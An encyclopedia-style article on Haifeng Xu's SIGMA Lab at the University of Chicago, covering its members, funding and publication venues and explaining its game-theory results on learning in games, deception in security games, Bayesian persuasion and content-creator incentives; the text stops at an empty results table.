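# The SIGMA Lab at the University of Chicago: founding, members and research agenda

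## The lab's founding, people, funding and publication venues

The Strategic IntelliGence for Machine Agents (SIGMA) Lab is Haifeng Xu's research group at the University of Chicago, where Xu holds a joint post in the Department of Computer Science and the Data Science Institute. The group works where machine learning and economics overlap. Some of its research concerns algorithms that interact with people, firms or programs that have their own interests and may withhold or misreport information. The rest applies economic theory to questions in machine learning: what a dataset is worth, how to price it, and how to reward people who create training material. Most of the work is mathematical. The researchers usually model a market or contest and prove theorems about its outcome, and they also run simulations and a few live tests. Since August 2025 the lab has also run Prophet Arena, a public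 benchmark that scores language models on forecasts of real events.

### Xu's career and the start of the lab

Xu finished a PhD at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2018, spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, and in August 2019 became Alan Batson Assistant Professor of computer science at Virginia. Those dates come from the University of Virginia's *Haifeng Xu* page, which still lists him as a visiting professor. At USC he worked with his adviser Shaddin Dughmi, who studies the theory of revealing information strategically, and with Milind Tambe, who applies game theory to scheduling security patrols. The University of Chicago department's page lists his prizes beginning with his time at USC. In 2016 he won a best paper and a best student paper award from AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, and in 2019 he received an honorable mention in one dissertation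 competition and was runner-up in another.

Xu moved to Chicago in 2022. That August, a University of Chicago hiring announcement introduced him as a new assistant professor with more than 55 publications who "directs" SIGMA. In late November, a university news report on three papers he had at the NeurIPS machine learning conference described him as still establishing the lab. Both descriptions could be accurate if he named the lab before recruiting its members. The August announcement is the earliest dated use of the name, which does not appear on Virginia's pages about him. Some of the lab's funding came from Virginia (see below).

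Xu is now an associate professor, the rank listed on his department's page. The university seems not to have announced the promotion, so its exact date is unclear. The speaker's note for his September 29, 2025 talk, *Towards Agentic Intelligence*, lists him as an assistant professor. If that note was up to date, he was promoted after the talk. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's profile still has the old title, and the profile on his funder's site uses both.

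### The agenda

Xu's five-page survey *The Economics of Machine Learning* (2023) is the fullest statement of the lab's purpose. It appeared in the early-career track of IJCAI, a general AI conference. Xu divides the agenda into machine learning for economics and economics for machine learning.

Machine learning for economics means algorithms that learn to act well in games and markets. Xu distinguishes this from the more familiar task of learning to detect patterns, but notes in a footnote that the boundary has blurred because systems such as ChatGPT need both. The main applications are recommendation platforms, where creators compete for exposure, and security, where an attacker may deliberately mislead a defender who is learning from the attacker's behavior.

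Economics for machine learning covers the pricing of data and models, and learning algorithms that still work when people try to game them. It also covers peer review, which Xu treats as an incentive problem. The big conferences receive more papers than they can review reliably, and authors know things about their own papers that reviewers don't. Xu, his student Jibang Wu and the statistician Weijie Su worked on a scheme in which each author ranks their own submissions and the organizers then adjust the reviewers' scores to agree with the ranking. They proved that, under certain conditions, honest ranking is an equilibrium even when papers have several authors.

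The survey also describes the lab's efforts to put this work into practice as of mid-2023. A large social media company was three weeks into a trial of the lab's rules for rewarding creators. The lab was building SIGym, a software testbed for strategic games, and planned to release it by the end of that year. It was talking to conference organizers about the peer review scheme. It was also working on a prototype marketplace to match people who need data for a model with people who hold it. Xu had described this idea to the university's reporter in 2022 as an "Uber for machine learning".

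The department's page cuts the work differently, into three themes:

- the economics of data and information, including selling, acquiring and exploiting it;
- machine learning among many agents under unequal information, conflicting incentives and deception;
- the allocation of resources against adversaries, for security and privacy.

The page lists these as the lab's recent focus, but the August 2022 hiring announcement used almost the same words, so they are better read as a description of the lab at its start. Language models appear in none of the three. By March 2025, the note for another of Xu's talks, *Rethinking Online Content Ecosystems through the Lens of Computational Economics*, described the focus as "agentic AI and data-driven decision making", and the September talk has nearly the same phrase. It is debatable how much the subject has changed, since an AI agent that bargains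 or competes with other agents is a fairly direct example of what the lab already studied.

### The basic concepts

A few terms from game theory appear in all of this work. An online shopping platform and its sellers can illustrate each one.

A *strategic agent* is a person, firm or program that chooses its actions to serve its own goals and anticipates what others will do. For example, a seller might rewrite product descriptions because the platform's ranking rewards certain keywords. *Private information* is relevant information that one party has and another lacks. In this example, the seller knows how well made the goods are, and the platform knows what shoppers have been searching for.

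An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. For example, sellers' prices are in equilibrium if no seller could earn more by changing its price while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Sellers might all be better off if they all stopped stuffing keywords, even though each would lose by stopping alone.

*Regret* measures how much worse a learner did over time than a stated benchmark, usually the best fixed choice in hindsight. Say the platform uses ranking rule $a_t$ on day $t$ and earns $u_t(a_t)$. After $T$ days its regret is

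$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t).$$

A "no-regret" algorithm is one for which $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average daily shortfall shrinks toward zero. The formula credits the alternative rule with what it would have earned against the sellers' actual behavior, although strategic sellers would probably have behaved differently under a different rule. The benchmark can also be something other than a fixed choice. The National Science Foundation's record of research under one of Xu's grants includes work by You Zu, Krishnamurthy Iyer and Xu on a platform that has to recommend products from new sellers without knowing how quality is distributed among them, which measured regret against a platform that knows the distribution.

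A *mechanism* is a set of rules, such as an auction or a payment scheme, designed so that self-interested behavior leads to a desired result. For example, the platform might ask each new seller for a deposit and return it only if few buyers send the goods back. Sellers of good products lose nothing by agreeing, while sellers of shoddy ones stay away, so the platform can separate the two groups without inspecting any products.

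*Information design* influences people's decisions by choosing what to reveal, and to whom, without changing the payments. Dughmi (2017) describes a designer who controls the agents' access to information and wants the best result at the equilibrium that follows. A small calculation shows why partial disclosure can be so valuable. Xu's slides for a 2018 talk, *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, use the example of an academic adviser writing recommendation letters, but the same numbers work for a platform. Suppose one third of products are good. A buyer gains $1+\epsilon$, slightly more than 1, from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one.

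- With no information the buyer expects $(1+\epsilon)/3 - 2/3$, which is negative, and buys nothing.
- With full disclosure the buyer buys the good third.
- If the platform recommends every good product and a random half of the bad ones, two thirds of products carry a recommendation and half of those are good. The buyer expects $\epsilon/2$ from a recommended product, which is just above zero, and buys.

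Sales double compared with full disclosure, and the platform achieves this without deceiving the buyer, who knows the policy. But the buyer loses nearly all of the gain, which averages $\epsilon/3$ per product instead of the $(1+\epsilon)/3$ under full disclosure. Xu told the university's reporter in 2022 that information design is about using information strategically to improve "a system's total welfare". A designer may adopt that goal, but the mathematics applies equally well to a selfish designer, and much of the literature assumes one.

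### Members and collaborators

The university's pages list a small number of people as Xu's students. Two have left for faculty jobs, Fan Yao at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Jibang Wu at New York University's business school, according to the University of Chicago department's report on its 2025 job placements. Both had published with Xu by 2021, before the move to Chicago, so the core of the group predates the lab.

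Wu's dissertation was on what he calls strategic alignment, the problem of building data-driven systems that take account of their users' incentives. It won a $5,000 award from the Stigler Center, which gives up to five a year for dissertations on political economy and regulation. Wu was the first computer science student at Chicago to receive one. The center is part of the Booth School of Business, and Xu had said in 2022 that he hoped to build links with the school. In the University of Chicago article on the award, Wu said platforms weren't interested in the algorithms because using them would mean rebuilding much of what they have, and weak competition and regulation gave them little reason to do so. Xu's March 2025 abstract reports live tests on Instagram Reels, which suggests some interest from industry, though tests don't establish adoption.

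Current students include Alec Sun and Anri Gu. Sun works on information design and has degrees in mathematics and computer science from Harvard, according to his University of Chicago profile. Gu began the PhD in September 2025. Gu's CV lists Xu as adviser and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who also studies strategic agents in markets, as a previous adviser.

The lab membership of the rest of the Prophet Arena team is less clear. The author note in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper that describes the benchmark, lists Sida Li at Chicago, Qingchuan Yang at USC and Simon Mahns at Meta. Yang and Wu did part of the work at Chicago. These details don't establish who was formally a member of the lab, or in what role. Yuwei Cheng co-authored four of Xu's conference papers from 2025 and 2026, which looks like a student's record, but co-authorship alone doesn't establish Cheng's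 membership or role either.

Many of Xu's most frequent co-authors were never in the lab. ML Anthology's *Xu, Haifeng* page, a list of his machine learning and AI papers, has 11 entries with Hongning Wang, who was at Virginia when they began working together. Xu wrote most of the research on recommendation platforms with Wang, with Fan Yao as first author and often with the Virginia economist Denis Nekipelov. Ten entries are with Tambe, all but one from 2020 or earlier. Xu has also written repeatedly with Thanh Nguyen on deception in security, and with David Parkes and Yiling Chen of Harvard on incentives and information.

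Google is the lab's main industrial partner. Zhe Feng and Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru of Google Research wrote one of the three 2022 NeurIPS papers with Xu. It studies how advertisers should bid when they can't tell for some time whether an ad worked. Feng was still a co-author in 2026. Four other Google researchers were Xu's co-authors on the auction paper that won a best paper award at the 2024 Web Conference. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Xu said that research teams in companies each look after one step of the pipeline, while academics can study the platform as a whole.

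### Funding

In the 2023 survey Xu thanks four sources of money. At least two, and probably three, date from his time in Virginia.

The best-documented funding is a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, number CCF-2132506. It is probably the award announced in the University of Virginia's *Haifeng Xu Awarded NSF Grant*, titled "Algorithmic Persuasion: Re-creating the Success of Mechanism Design", which funds research on using information to steer an attacker's choice of target. The announcement gives no number, but the "CCF" prefix matches the NSF division it names, and the first two digits of an NSF number normally give the fiscal year, here 2021, when Xu was at Virginia. A second number, 2303372, appears next to the first on the NSF's record for *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, a 2022 paper. The NSF most likely reissued the grant under this number when Xu changed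 universities. Work credited to the second number extends well beyond security, to contracts, product recommendations and the difficulty of computing an equilibrium when several parties try to persuade the same person.

The Google Faculty Research Award also precedes the lab, since the department's list of honors dates it to 2020. The survey mentions a "3CAV seed grant" without explanation. The name suggests the University of Virginia, whose teams are the Cavaliers. The fourth source is Army Research Office award W911NF-23-1-0030. The "23" is probably the fiscal year again, which would make this the only one of the four grants that Xu received after moving to Chicago. The survey gives no purpose, amount or period for any of them. Neither the survey nor the department's page ties the Army grant to a project, though it may support the work on adversaries and deception.

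The department's page lists two more funders, the Office of Naval Research and Schmidt Sciences. It gives no award number or topic for the Office of Naval Research. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, made Xu a 2023 Early Career Fellow in its AI2050 program, though the department's list of honors includes the fellowship under both 2023 and 2024. According to the University of Chicago's *Haifeng Xu named a AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, Schmidt Sciences picks roughly 10 to 20 early-career researchers a year worldwide and supports a two-year project for each. The announcement doesn't give the amount. Xu's project is on how generative AI changes the incentives to create online content. Schmidt Sciences' *Haifeng Xu* page lists four papers among the project's results, but two of them, on contract design and on learning from unreliable human feedback, are not closely related to that topic, so the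 fellowship has evidently served as fairly general support for the lab.

### Where the lab publishes

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and a group's choice of conference shows whom it is trying to reach. dblp, the field's standard bibliography, combines several people named Haifeng Xu on one page that lists more than 140 conference papers, so its total can't be used to count Xu's papers. The ML Anthology list is cleaner and has 65 entries, though one, a 2025 NeurIPS paper on convex optimization, has none of Xu's usual co-authors or subjects and may be someone else's. The table splits this list at the end of 2022, the year the lab began.

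| Venue | Community | 2014–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | machine learning, broadly | 7 | 8 |
| ICML | machine learning, broadly | 6 | 5 |
| ICLR | machine learning, especially neural networks | 0 | 7 |
| ICML workshops | early or repeat showings of papers | 0 | 6 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 11 | 2 |
| IJCAI | AI in general | 6 | 2 |
| UAI | reasoning under uncertainty | 1 | 1 |
| COLT | mathematical theory of learning | 1 | 0 |
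| JMLR and TMLR | machine learning journals | 0 | 2 |

AAAI and IJCAI, which have long published research on security games, account for 17 of the 32 earlier entries and 4 of the 33 later ones. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rise from 13 entries to 20. The later total slightly overstates the lab's output, since all six workshop entries and one of the journal articles are versions of papers that also appeared elsewhere.

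The larger distortion is on the economics side, because ML Anthology leaves out the conferences where computer scientists and economists meet. The main one is EC, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, where Xu had at least three papers in 2021 and 2022. ML Anthology also omits WINE, a smaller conference on web and internet economics, where a paper from the lab's NSF-funded work appeared in 2023, and The Web Conference, which draws people who build and study search engines, recommendation systems and online markets. IR Anthology's *Haifeng Xu* page lists papers of his at The Web Conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026, on auctions for language models, persuasion that protects privacy, and human creators competing with generative AI. A full count would therefore make the lab look less like a pure machine learning group than the table does, but it would still cover only Xu's own papers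 and miss anything his students published without him.

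## Learning and deception between strategic agents

In *The Economics of Machine Learning*, Xu describes the lab's theory of how agents learn from, mislead and persuade one another. The main results come from five papers, four of which Xu wrote before moving to Chicago, so the lab started out with most of this theory.

### Learning to drop bad actions

In a simple game, a row player chooses Up or Down and a column player chooses Left or Right. Up gives the row player 3 against Left and 0 against Right, while Down always gives 1. The column player always gets a higher payoff from Right. Left is therefore a *dominated* action, meaning that another action does better whatever the opponent does. Up isn't dominated at first, because it is the best reply to Left. But once the column player drops Left, Up gives 0 and Down gives 1, so Up becomes dominated too. Repeatedly removing dominated actions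 leaves only Down and Right, the game's one equilibrium.

In *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) asked how quickly learning algorithms eliminate all iteratively dominated actions. In their model, each player sees only a noisy payoff for the action it has just played and may not know that it has an opponent. They presented the paper at the COLT conference in 2022 and have since retitled it *Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability*.

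Standard no-regret algorithms eventually reach this outcome, but they can be extremely slow. Many of them score each action by its total payoff so far. Suppose the column player takes 100 rounds to stop playing Left. By then Up has earned a score of 300, and Down would have earned 100. Down now gains only 1 per round on Up, so it needs another 200 rounds to catch up. The whole process takes 300 rounds, three times as long as the first step. In a longer game, the row player's switch can make another of the column player's actions bad, and so on, and each step can multiply the elapsed time again.

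The proof uses a game called "diamond in the rough". Each player has $K$ actions, and the players must take turns discarding them, over $2K-2$ steps, to reach the pair of actions that is best for both. A player who moves too far ahead of the other receives a penalty. The theorem covers dual averaging, a broad family of no-regret algorithms, with learning rates that never increase. If the penalty is large enough, then with probability at least 1/4 one of the players still gives its equilibrium action zero probability at round $3^{K-2}$. With 20 actions each, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if players see the exact expected payoff of every action, so noise doesn't explain the delay.

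The problem remains under a stricter guarantee, no *swap* regret, which requires that a player couldn't have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it was played. In a ten-action version of the game, the best algorithm known at the time would need $10^{13}$ rounds to guarantee that no such swap gains more than a billionth. Even with that guarantee, the players may never play the best pair, and may get at most half the payoff they could have had. The possible gain from switching can be tiny even when the actions are far from equilibrium.

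The authors' remedy is Exp3-DH, a version of the standard Exp3 algorithm with "diminishing history". It updates the score $y_i$ of each action $i$ by

$$y_i(t+1) = \left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^{\beta} y_i(t) + \tilde{u}_i(t),$$

where $\tilde{u}_i(t)$ is the estimated payoff from the latest round and $\beta$ sets how fast old payoffs fade. At round $t$, a payoff from round $\tau$ has a weight of roughly $(\tau/t)^\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, payoffs from halfway back count for about a thousandth of current ones, and in the small game above Down would catch up in about 11 rounds instead of 200. If $\beta$ is close to the number of elimination steps, the delays no longer compound. Wu and colleagues proved that the total number of rounds is then polynomial in the number of players and actions and in the inverse of the smallest payoff gap.

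The proof requires every player to run Exp3-DH, which is a strong assumption, since a firm can't choose its rivals' software. In self-play simulations of the 20-action game, Exp3-DH did far better than five other algorithms, which completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 steps in 100 million rounds.

Faster elimination isn't always good for the players. The same paper includes simulations of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't judge the quality of used cars. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, owners of the best cars withdraw, the average falls, and the process repeats until trade collapses. With Exp3-DH, trade collapses sooner. The idea that learners in games need to forget also appears in later work by others. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) cites a paper titled *Fast last-iterate convergence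 of learning in games requires forgetful algorithms*.

### Inferring an opponent's goals

An Exp3-DH player ignores what its opponent wants. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, the only one of the five papers with a Chicago address, tried to infer that from the opponent's behavior. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and a follower sees it and responds. The leader might be a platform setting prices or a security agency scheduling patrols.

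A perfectly rational follower gives away little. If it picks option A over option B, the leader learns that A is better but not by how much, and earlier researchers had shown that reconstructing the payoffs from such choices can take exponentially many observations. The authors instead assumed *quantal response*, a standard model of imperfect choice in which better options are more likely but not certain. If $v_j(x)$ is the follower's expected utility from option $j$ when the leader plays $x$, the follower picks $j$ with probability

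$$y_j = \frac{e^{\lambda v_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda v_k(x)}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how rational the follower is, from random choice at zero toward perfect rationality as $\lambda$ grows. With two options, the formula rearranges to $v_1 - v_2 = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(y_1/y_2)$, so for a known $\lambda$, how often the follower picks the worse option shows how much worse it is. If $\lambda = 1$ and the follower chooses the options 73% and 27% of the time, the utility gap is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

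If the leader has $m$ actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, it can recover every utility difference that matters by playing $m$ well-chosen strategies, however many actions the follower has. Absolute utility levels remain unknown, but the leader doesn't need them to choose its best strategy. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to $m/(\rho\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\rho$ is the probability of the follower's rarest choice. In the PURE method, the leader plays each of its actions many times, records how often the follower makes each choice, and fits the utilities to those frequencies.

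Knowing the gaps can change what the leader should do. In one of the paper's examples, the follower gets 1 from one option and 0.9 from another. A rational follower always picks the better option, in which case the leader gets 1.1 from its first action and 0.9 from its second, so it should choose the first. But if the follower picks the worse option, the first action gives the leader −99 and the second gives it 100. With $\lambda = 8$, the default in the paper's simulations, the follower would pick the worse option about 31% of the time. The leader would then lose about 30 on average with the first action and gain about 32 with the second.

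The method depends on knowing $\lambda$. The same 73–27 split implies a gap of only 0.12 if $\lambda$ is 8, and choice data from a single follower can't separate $\lambda$ from the size of the gaps. The paper takes $\lambda$ as given, citing experiments with people that put it between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 16$, a follower would choose an option that is worse by 1 about once for every nine million times it chose the better one, so $\rho$ can become very small. A variant called PURE-Exp tries other leader strategies when the follower keeps making the same choice, but its accuracy also falls as $\lambda$ rises.

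All the tests used artificial games, some with 10 million observations, because the researchers couldn't access the sensitive security datasets. The case for practical use is therefore fairly weak, at least in security, where a defender may see very few attacks. But Xu told the University of Chicago's reporter in 2022 that a cybersecurity team could use the approach to learn an attacker's incentives. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), by other researchers, develops the same approach for followers who choose from a continuous range of actions.

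### Deception in security games

Quantal response accounts for an attacker's mistakes but not for deliberate deception, which an attacker might attempt if it knows that the defender is studying past attacks. In *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, Nguyen and Xu (2019) modeled an attacker who consistently acts as if it had different goals. The defender has a limited number of guards and chooses the probability of protecting each target. The attacker sees those probabilities and picks a target, breaking ties in the defender's favor.

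They proved that if the attacker can imitate any goals at all, its best deception always leads the defender to the same strategy, *maximin*, which makes the defender's worst possible outcome as good as it can be. In other words, the attacker does best by pretending, more or less, to want whatever hurts the defender most, regardless of what it really wants. The paper illustrates this with one guard and three targets:

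| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | 1 / −3 | 3 / −2 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker's true payoff if guarded / unguarded | −3 / 2 | −1 / 1 | −1 / 1 |
| Protection against an honest attacker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Protection against a deceptive attacker | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The attacker hits target 3 in both cases. If the attacker is honest, the attacker and defender each get 1/3 on average. A deceptive attacker pretends to have little interest in target 3, finds it unguarded and gets 1, and the defender gets 0.

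If attackers can imitate anything, a defender could skip learning from attack data and play maximin from the start. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) independently found, in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, that manipulation normally leads the defender to maximin.

An attacker gains nothing by lying in a zero-sum game, where the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. The theorem does not hold for Stackelberg games in general, and real attackers may not be able to imitate every goal convincingly. For attackers with restricted options, Nguyen and Xu gave an optimization method instead of a general formula.

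Defenders can also deceive attackers. For example, rangers can hide from poachers or use drones to make patrols look heavier than they are. In *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?*, Nguyen and Xu (2022) modeled a defender who can raise or lower the apparent protection of each target by a limited amount, and compared three kinds of attacker.

- *An ignorant attacker* believes what it sees. Against this attacker, a defender with one guard and a small ability to hide protection can sometimes do better than an honest defender with unlimited guards. Heavy visible protection may scare the attacker away from the very target where the defender would most like to be attacked.
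- *A maximin attacker* knows about the deception and assumes that each target has the heaviest protection consistent with what it sees. Deception can still help, but it never does better than unlimited guards.
- *An equilibrium attacker* reasons fully about the defender's incentives. The authors found an equilibrium in which this attacker ignores the display altogether. The attacker does as well as it would without deception, while the defender usually does worse.

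The last result concerns the value of commitment. In an ordinary security game, the defender benefits from moving first because the attacker sees the patrols and adjusts to them. If the defender can fake what the attacker sees, the attacker has no reason to trust the display, and the defender loses that advantage. In the model, this happens even if the defender displays its patrols truthfully, so the ability to deceive is enough to cause the harm. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria that are better for the defender.

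In simulations with 100 targets, the defender did clearly better with deception than with honest patrols against ignorant and maximin attackers, but substantially worse against equilibrium attackers. Whether to deceive therefore depends on how sophisticated the attacker is, which the defender may not know. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), also by other researchers, combines deception by the defender with quantal response and treats it as insurance against misjudging the attacker.

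### The SIGym testbed

Xu had promised SIGym by the end of 2023, and the lab did release it, though the release date is unclear. SIGym, short for *Strategic Interation Gym* (the misspelling is the lab's), is a small Python library for leader-follower games. A user writes a strategy for the leader and tests it against an attacker that chooses at random, responds perfectly, follows quantal response or uses one of three other rules.

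The sigym package falls well short of the survey's plan for complex, large-scale simulations of games important to national security. The example in its documentation has three actions per player and lasts two rounds. The package is at version 0.0.1 and is hosted on an index that developers use for trial uploads. Its code repository, lab-sigma's *sigym Package*, has 25 commits and no formal releases.

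### Persuading while still learning the odds

The earlier example of a platform recommending products is a case of *Bayesian persuasion*, the basic model of information design with one sender and one receiver. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced it in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but has to report the result honestly. As with the platform, partial disclosure works best. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of defendants, and because half of them are guilty, the judge convicts them all. That is twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would produce.

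This plan depends on knowing the 30% figure. If the true rate is 29%, an incriminating result means only a 48.8% chance of guilt, and a judge who knows the rate convicts nobody. If it is 31%, the plan still yields convictions in 60.6% of cases, close to the best possible 62%. Overestimating the rate therefore loses far more convictions than underestimating it.

A platform that doesn't yet know the quality of its new sellers' products has the same problem. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) studies how such a sender can learn the odds over $T$ rounds. In the model, the receivers don't know the odds either, but each recommendation must still be in the receiver's interest to follow, partly because a platform has a reputation to protect.

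Their algorithm, Rai (short for "robustness against ignorance"), keeps a set of plausible odds centered on the frequencies seen so far. In each round it picks the best plan that would persuade the receiver under all the odds in the set. In the prosecutor's case, this means planning for the lowest plausible rate of guilt. The set shrinks as evidence accumulates, with a radius of order $\sqrt{\log T / t}$ at round $t$. They proved that the sender's loss from this caution is at most proportional to the radius. Summing the loss over all rounds gives a total regret of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$, compared with a sender who knew the odds from the start.

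They also constructed a case in which any algorithm that reliably persuades has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ with probability close to one half. So Rai's regret grows at the optimal rate apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is less than 4 at a million rounds.

The upper bound includes a large constant factor, $20/(p_0^2 D)$, where $p_0$ is the lowest probability of any state and $D$ measures how much room for error there is in the beliefs that support each action. With two states and both values at 0.1, the bound isn't useful until several trillion rounds have passed. Rai may do much better in practice, but the proof establishes only the growth rate. The model also assumes that the sender observes the true state every round and that each receiver considers only the current round.

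### Later work on contracts

Several of the lab's later papers concern *contract design*, in which a principal hires an agent whose effort it can't observe and has to set payments according to results. This is also a leader-follower game, since the principal announces the payments and the agent then decides how hard to work. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) cites two examples from 2024. Jiarui Gan, who led the 2019 paper on manipulating defenders, wrote *Generalized Principal-Agency* with Minbiao Han, Wu and Xu, on a framework that covers contracts, information and games together. Wu and Xu also co-wrote *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, which applies contracts to problems where decisions are made over time.

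*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) cites a paper by Xu, Matteo Castiglioni and three others that reduces contract problems where the agent's private information has several dimensions to problems where it has only one. If the reduction is efficient, the seemingly simpler one-dimensional problem is about as hard as the general one.

Xu's 2026 article with Yakov Babichenko, Inbal Talgam-Cohen and Konstantin Zabarnyi, *Information design in the principal-agent problem*, combines the study of contracts with the research on persuasion. It appeared in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*, according to *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026). RankDBLP's list for the 2025 EC conference includes a paper by Xu, the economist Dirk Bergemann and four others on mechanisms that get participants to disclose what they want and what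 they know.

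## Incentives on content platforms and markets for data

The contracts described above set payments for one agent at a time, whereas a video platform sets payments for thousands of creators who also compete with one another for viewers.

### Competition for viewers

A creator who could cover either sports or travel will tend to choose the topic with the bigger audience. If sports is more popular and every creator chooses it, sports fans get more videos than they can watch and travel fans get none. In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) worked out how much users can lose in total from this kind of competition.

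In their model, each creator chooses what to make, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how relevant each item is to each user. The platform shows each user the $K$ most relevant items. The user picks the item with the highest sum of relevance and a random term, which stands for moods and tastes the platform can't predict. A parameter $\beta$ sets the size of the random term. Each creator's earnings equal the satisfaction of the users who choose their content, so welfare $W$, the users' total satisfaction, is also the creators' total earnings.

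The *price of anarchy* is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, competition can cost users half of what they could have had. Yao and colleagues used a broad definition of equilibrium that covers the long-run average behavior of any no-regret learners, so creators don't have to know the game or settle on fixed strategies. They proved that

$$\text{price of anarchy} < 1 + \frac{1}{c(\beta, K)},$$

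where $c$ is at least 1 and grows with both $\beta$ and $K$. The price of anarchy is therefore always below 2.

The proof relies on two facts. An extra creator adds less welfare when there are already more creators, and a creator always earns at least $c$ times the welfare their content adds. Let $W$ be the welfare at an equilibrium and $W^*$ the best possible welfare. Suppose each creator considers switching, alone, to what they would make in the best outcome. The first fact implies that the welfare added by these separate switches sums to at least $W^* - W$. The second implies that the creators would earn at least $c(W^* - W)$ in total from switching. Nobody gains by switching at an equilibrium, so the creators' current earnings, which total $W$, must be at least that large. Rearranging $W \geq c(W^* - W)$ gives the bound.

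The guarantee improves slowly as the platform recommends more items. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 2 for one recommendation, 1.84 for five and about 1.54 for a hundred. In simulations with five creators, the worst ratio was 1.72 with one recommendation and 1.42 with five.

The result also depends on paying creators for satisfaction instead of views. Suppose a platform shows each viewer one video. 100 casual viewers each get 0.01 units of satisfaction from a light video and none from an expert one, while 40 enthusiasts each get 1 unit from an expert video and none from a light one. One creator can make only light videos and another can make either. If the platform pays by views, the second creator also makes light videos, because splitting all 140 viewers brings 70 views and an expert video would bring only 40. Total satisfaction is then 1 instead of 41. Yao and colleagues proved that this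 loss has no upper limit when the platform shows one item or users' choices have almost no randomness. They note that platforms use both kinds of reward and tend to pay new creators by views.

### Backward rewards

In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023), Yao, Li and colleagues showed that every rule in a wide class of common reward rules loses a fixed share of welfare in some markets. These rules are *merit-based*: irrelevant content earns nothing, content earns at least as much as any less relevant content, and no creator earns more because a rival improved. They are also *monotone*, meaning that the total payout never falls when a creator's content becomes more relevant.

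The proof uses a game in which creators choose between a popular topic and several niches. In an example with 10 creators and 20 users, 11 users want the popular topic and the other 9 each want a different niche. The platform shows each user one item, and a creator who is alone on a topic earns 1 per user. If all ten creators choose the popular topic, monotonicity means that together they still earn at least 1 from each of its 11 users. Each creator's share is at least 1.1, and a creator who moved to a niche would earn only 1, so they all stay. Only 11 of the 20 users get what they want, although the ten creators could have served everyone. As the numbers grow, welfare falls toward half of the optimum. With $K$ recommendations, welfare is at most $K/(K+1)$ of the optimum, so a platform that shows five items loses at least a sixth of it.

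Yao and colleagues gave up monotonicity. Under their *backward rewarding mechanisms*, a creator's reward depends only on their own rank and score and on the scores of those ranked below them. If $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th highest relevance score among $n$ creators and $r_k$ is the attention that users give to the item in that position, the creator ranked $i$ earns

$$\sum_{k=i}^{n} r_k(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}), \qquad \sigma_{n+1} = 0.$$

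When users look at only one item, the top creator earns the difference between their score and the runner-up's. In the example, two equally good creators on the popular topic would earn nothing from it, so all but one creator switch to niche topics and every user is served.

The formula pays each creator exactly the welfare that users would lose if that creator disappeared. Any change that raises a creator's earnings after costs raises total welfare by the same amount, so creators who keep making profitable changes raise welfare until they reach an equilibrium. That equilibrium may be only a local optimum. The authors proved that the best outcome is always an equilibrium, but they couldn't rule out worse equilibria except in special cases such as the trend game. The platform also needs to know how attention falls with rank, or estimate suitable rewards by simulation. Creators may also object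 to a rule that can pay nothing for an excellent video because someone else made an equally good one.

### The live test

In mid-2023, Xu reported a trial of reward rules that was due to run for two more months. The published results cover three weeks and a different method, which changes recommendations but not payments. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, gave each group of users a weight and repeatedly multiplied it by $e^{-\alpha\bar\pi}$, where $\bar\pi$ is the group's recent satisfaction and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. After rescaling, this shifts weight from well-served groups to badly served ones.

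The platform normally offered each user only the most relevant 1% of new videos. The test relaxed that limit for groups with high weights, so more creators could reach those groups. The platform was probably Instagram. The authors don't name it, but three of them worked at Meta, and Xu's March 2025 abstract mentions tests on Instagram Reels. The treatment and control arms each had 3% of users and 3% of creators, and users saw new videos only from creators in their own arm.

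| Measure | Change against control |
|---|---|
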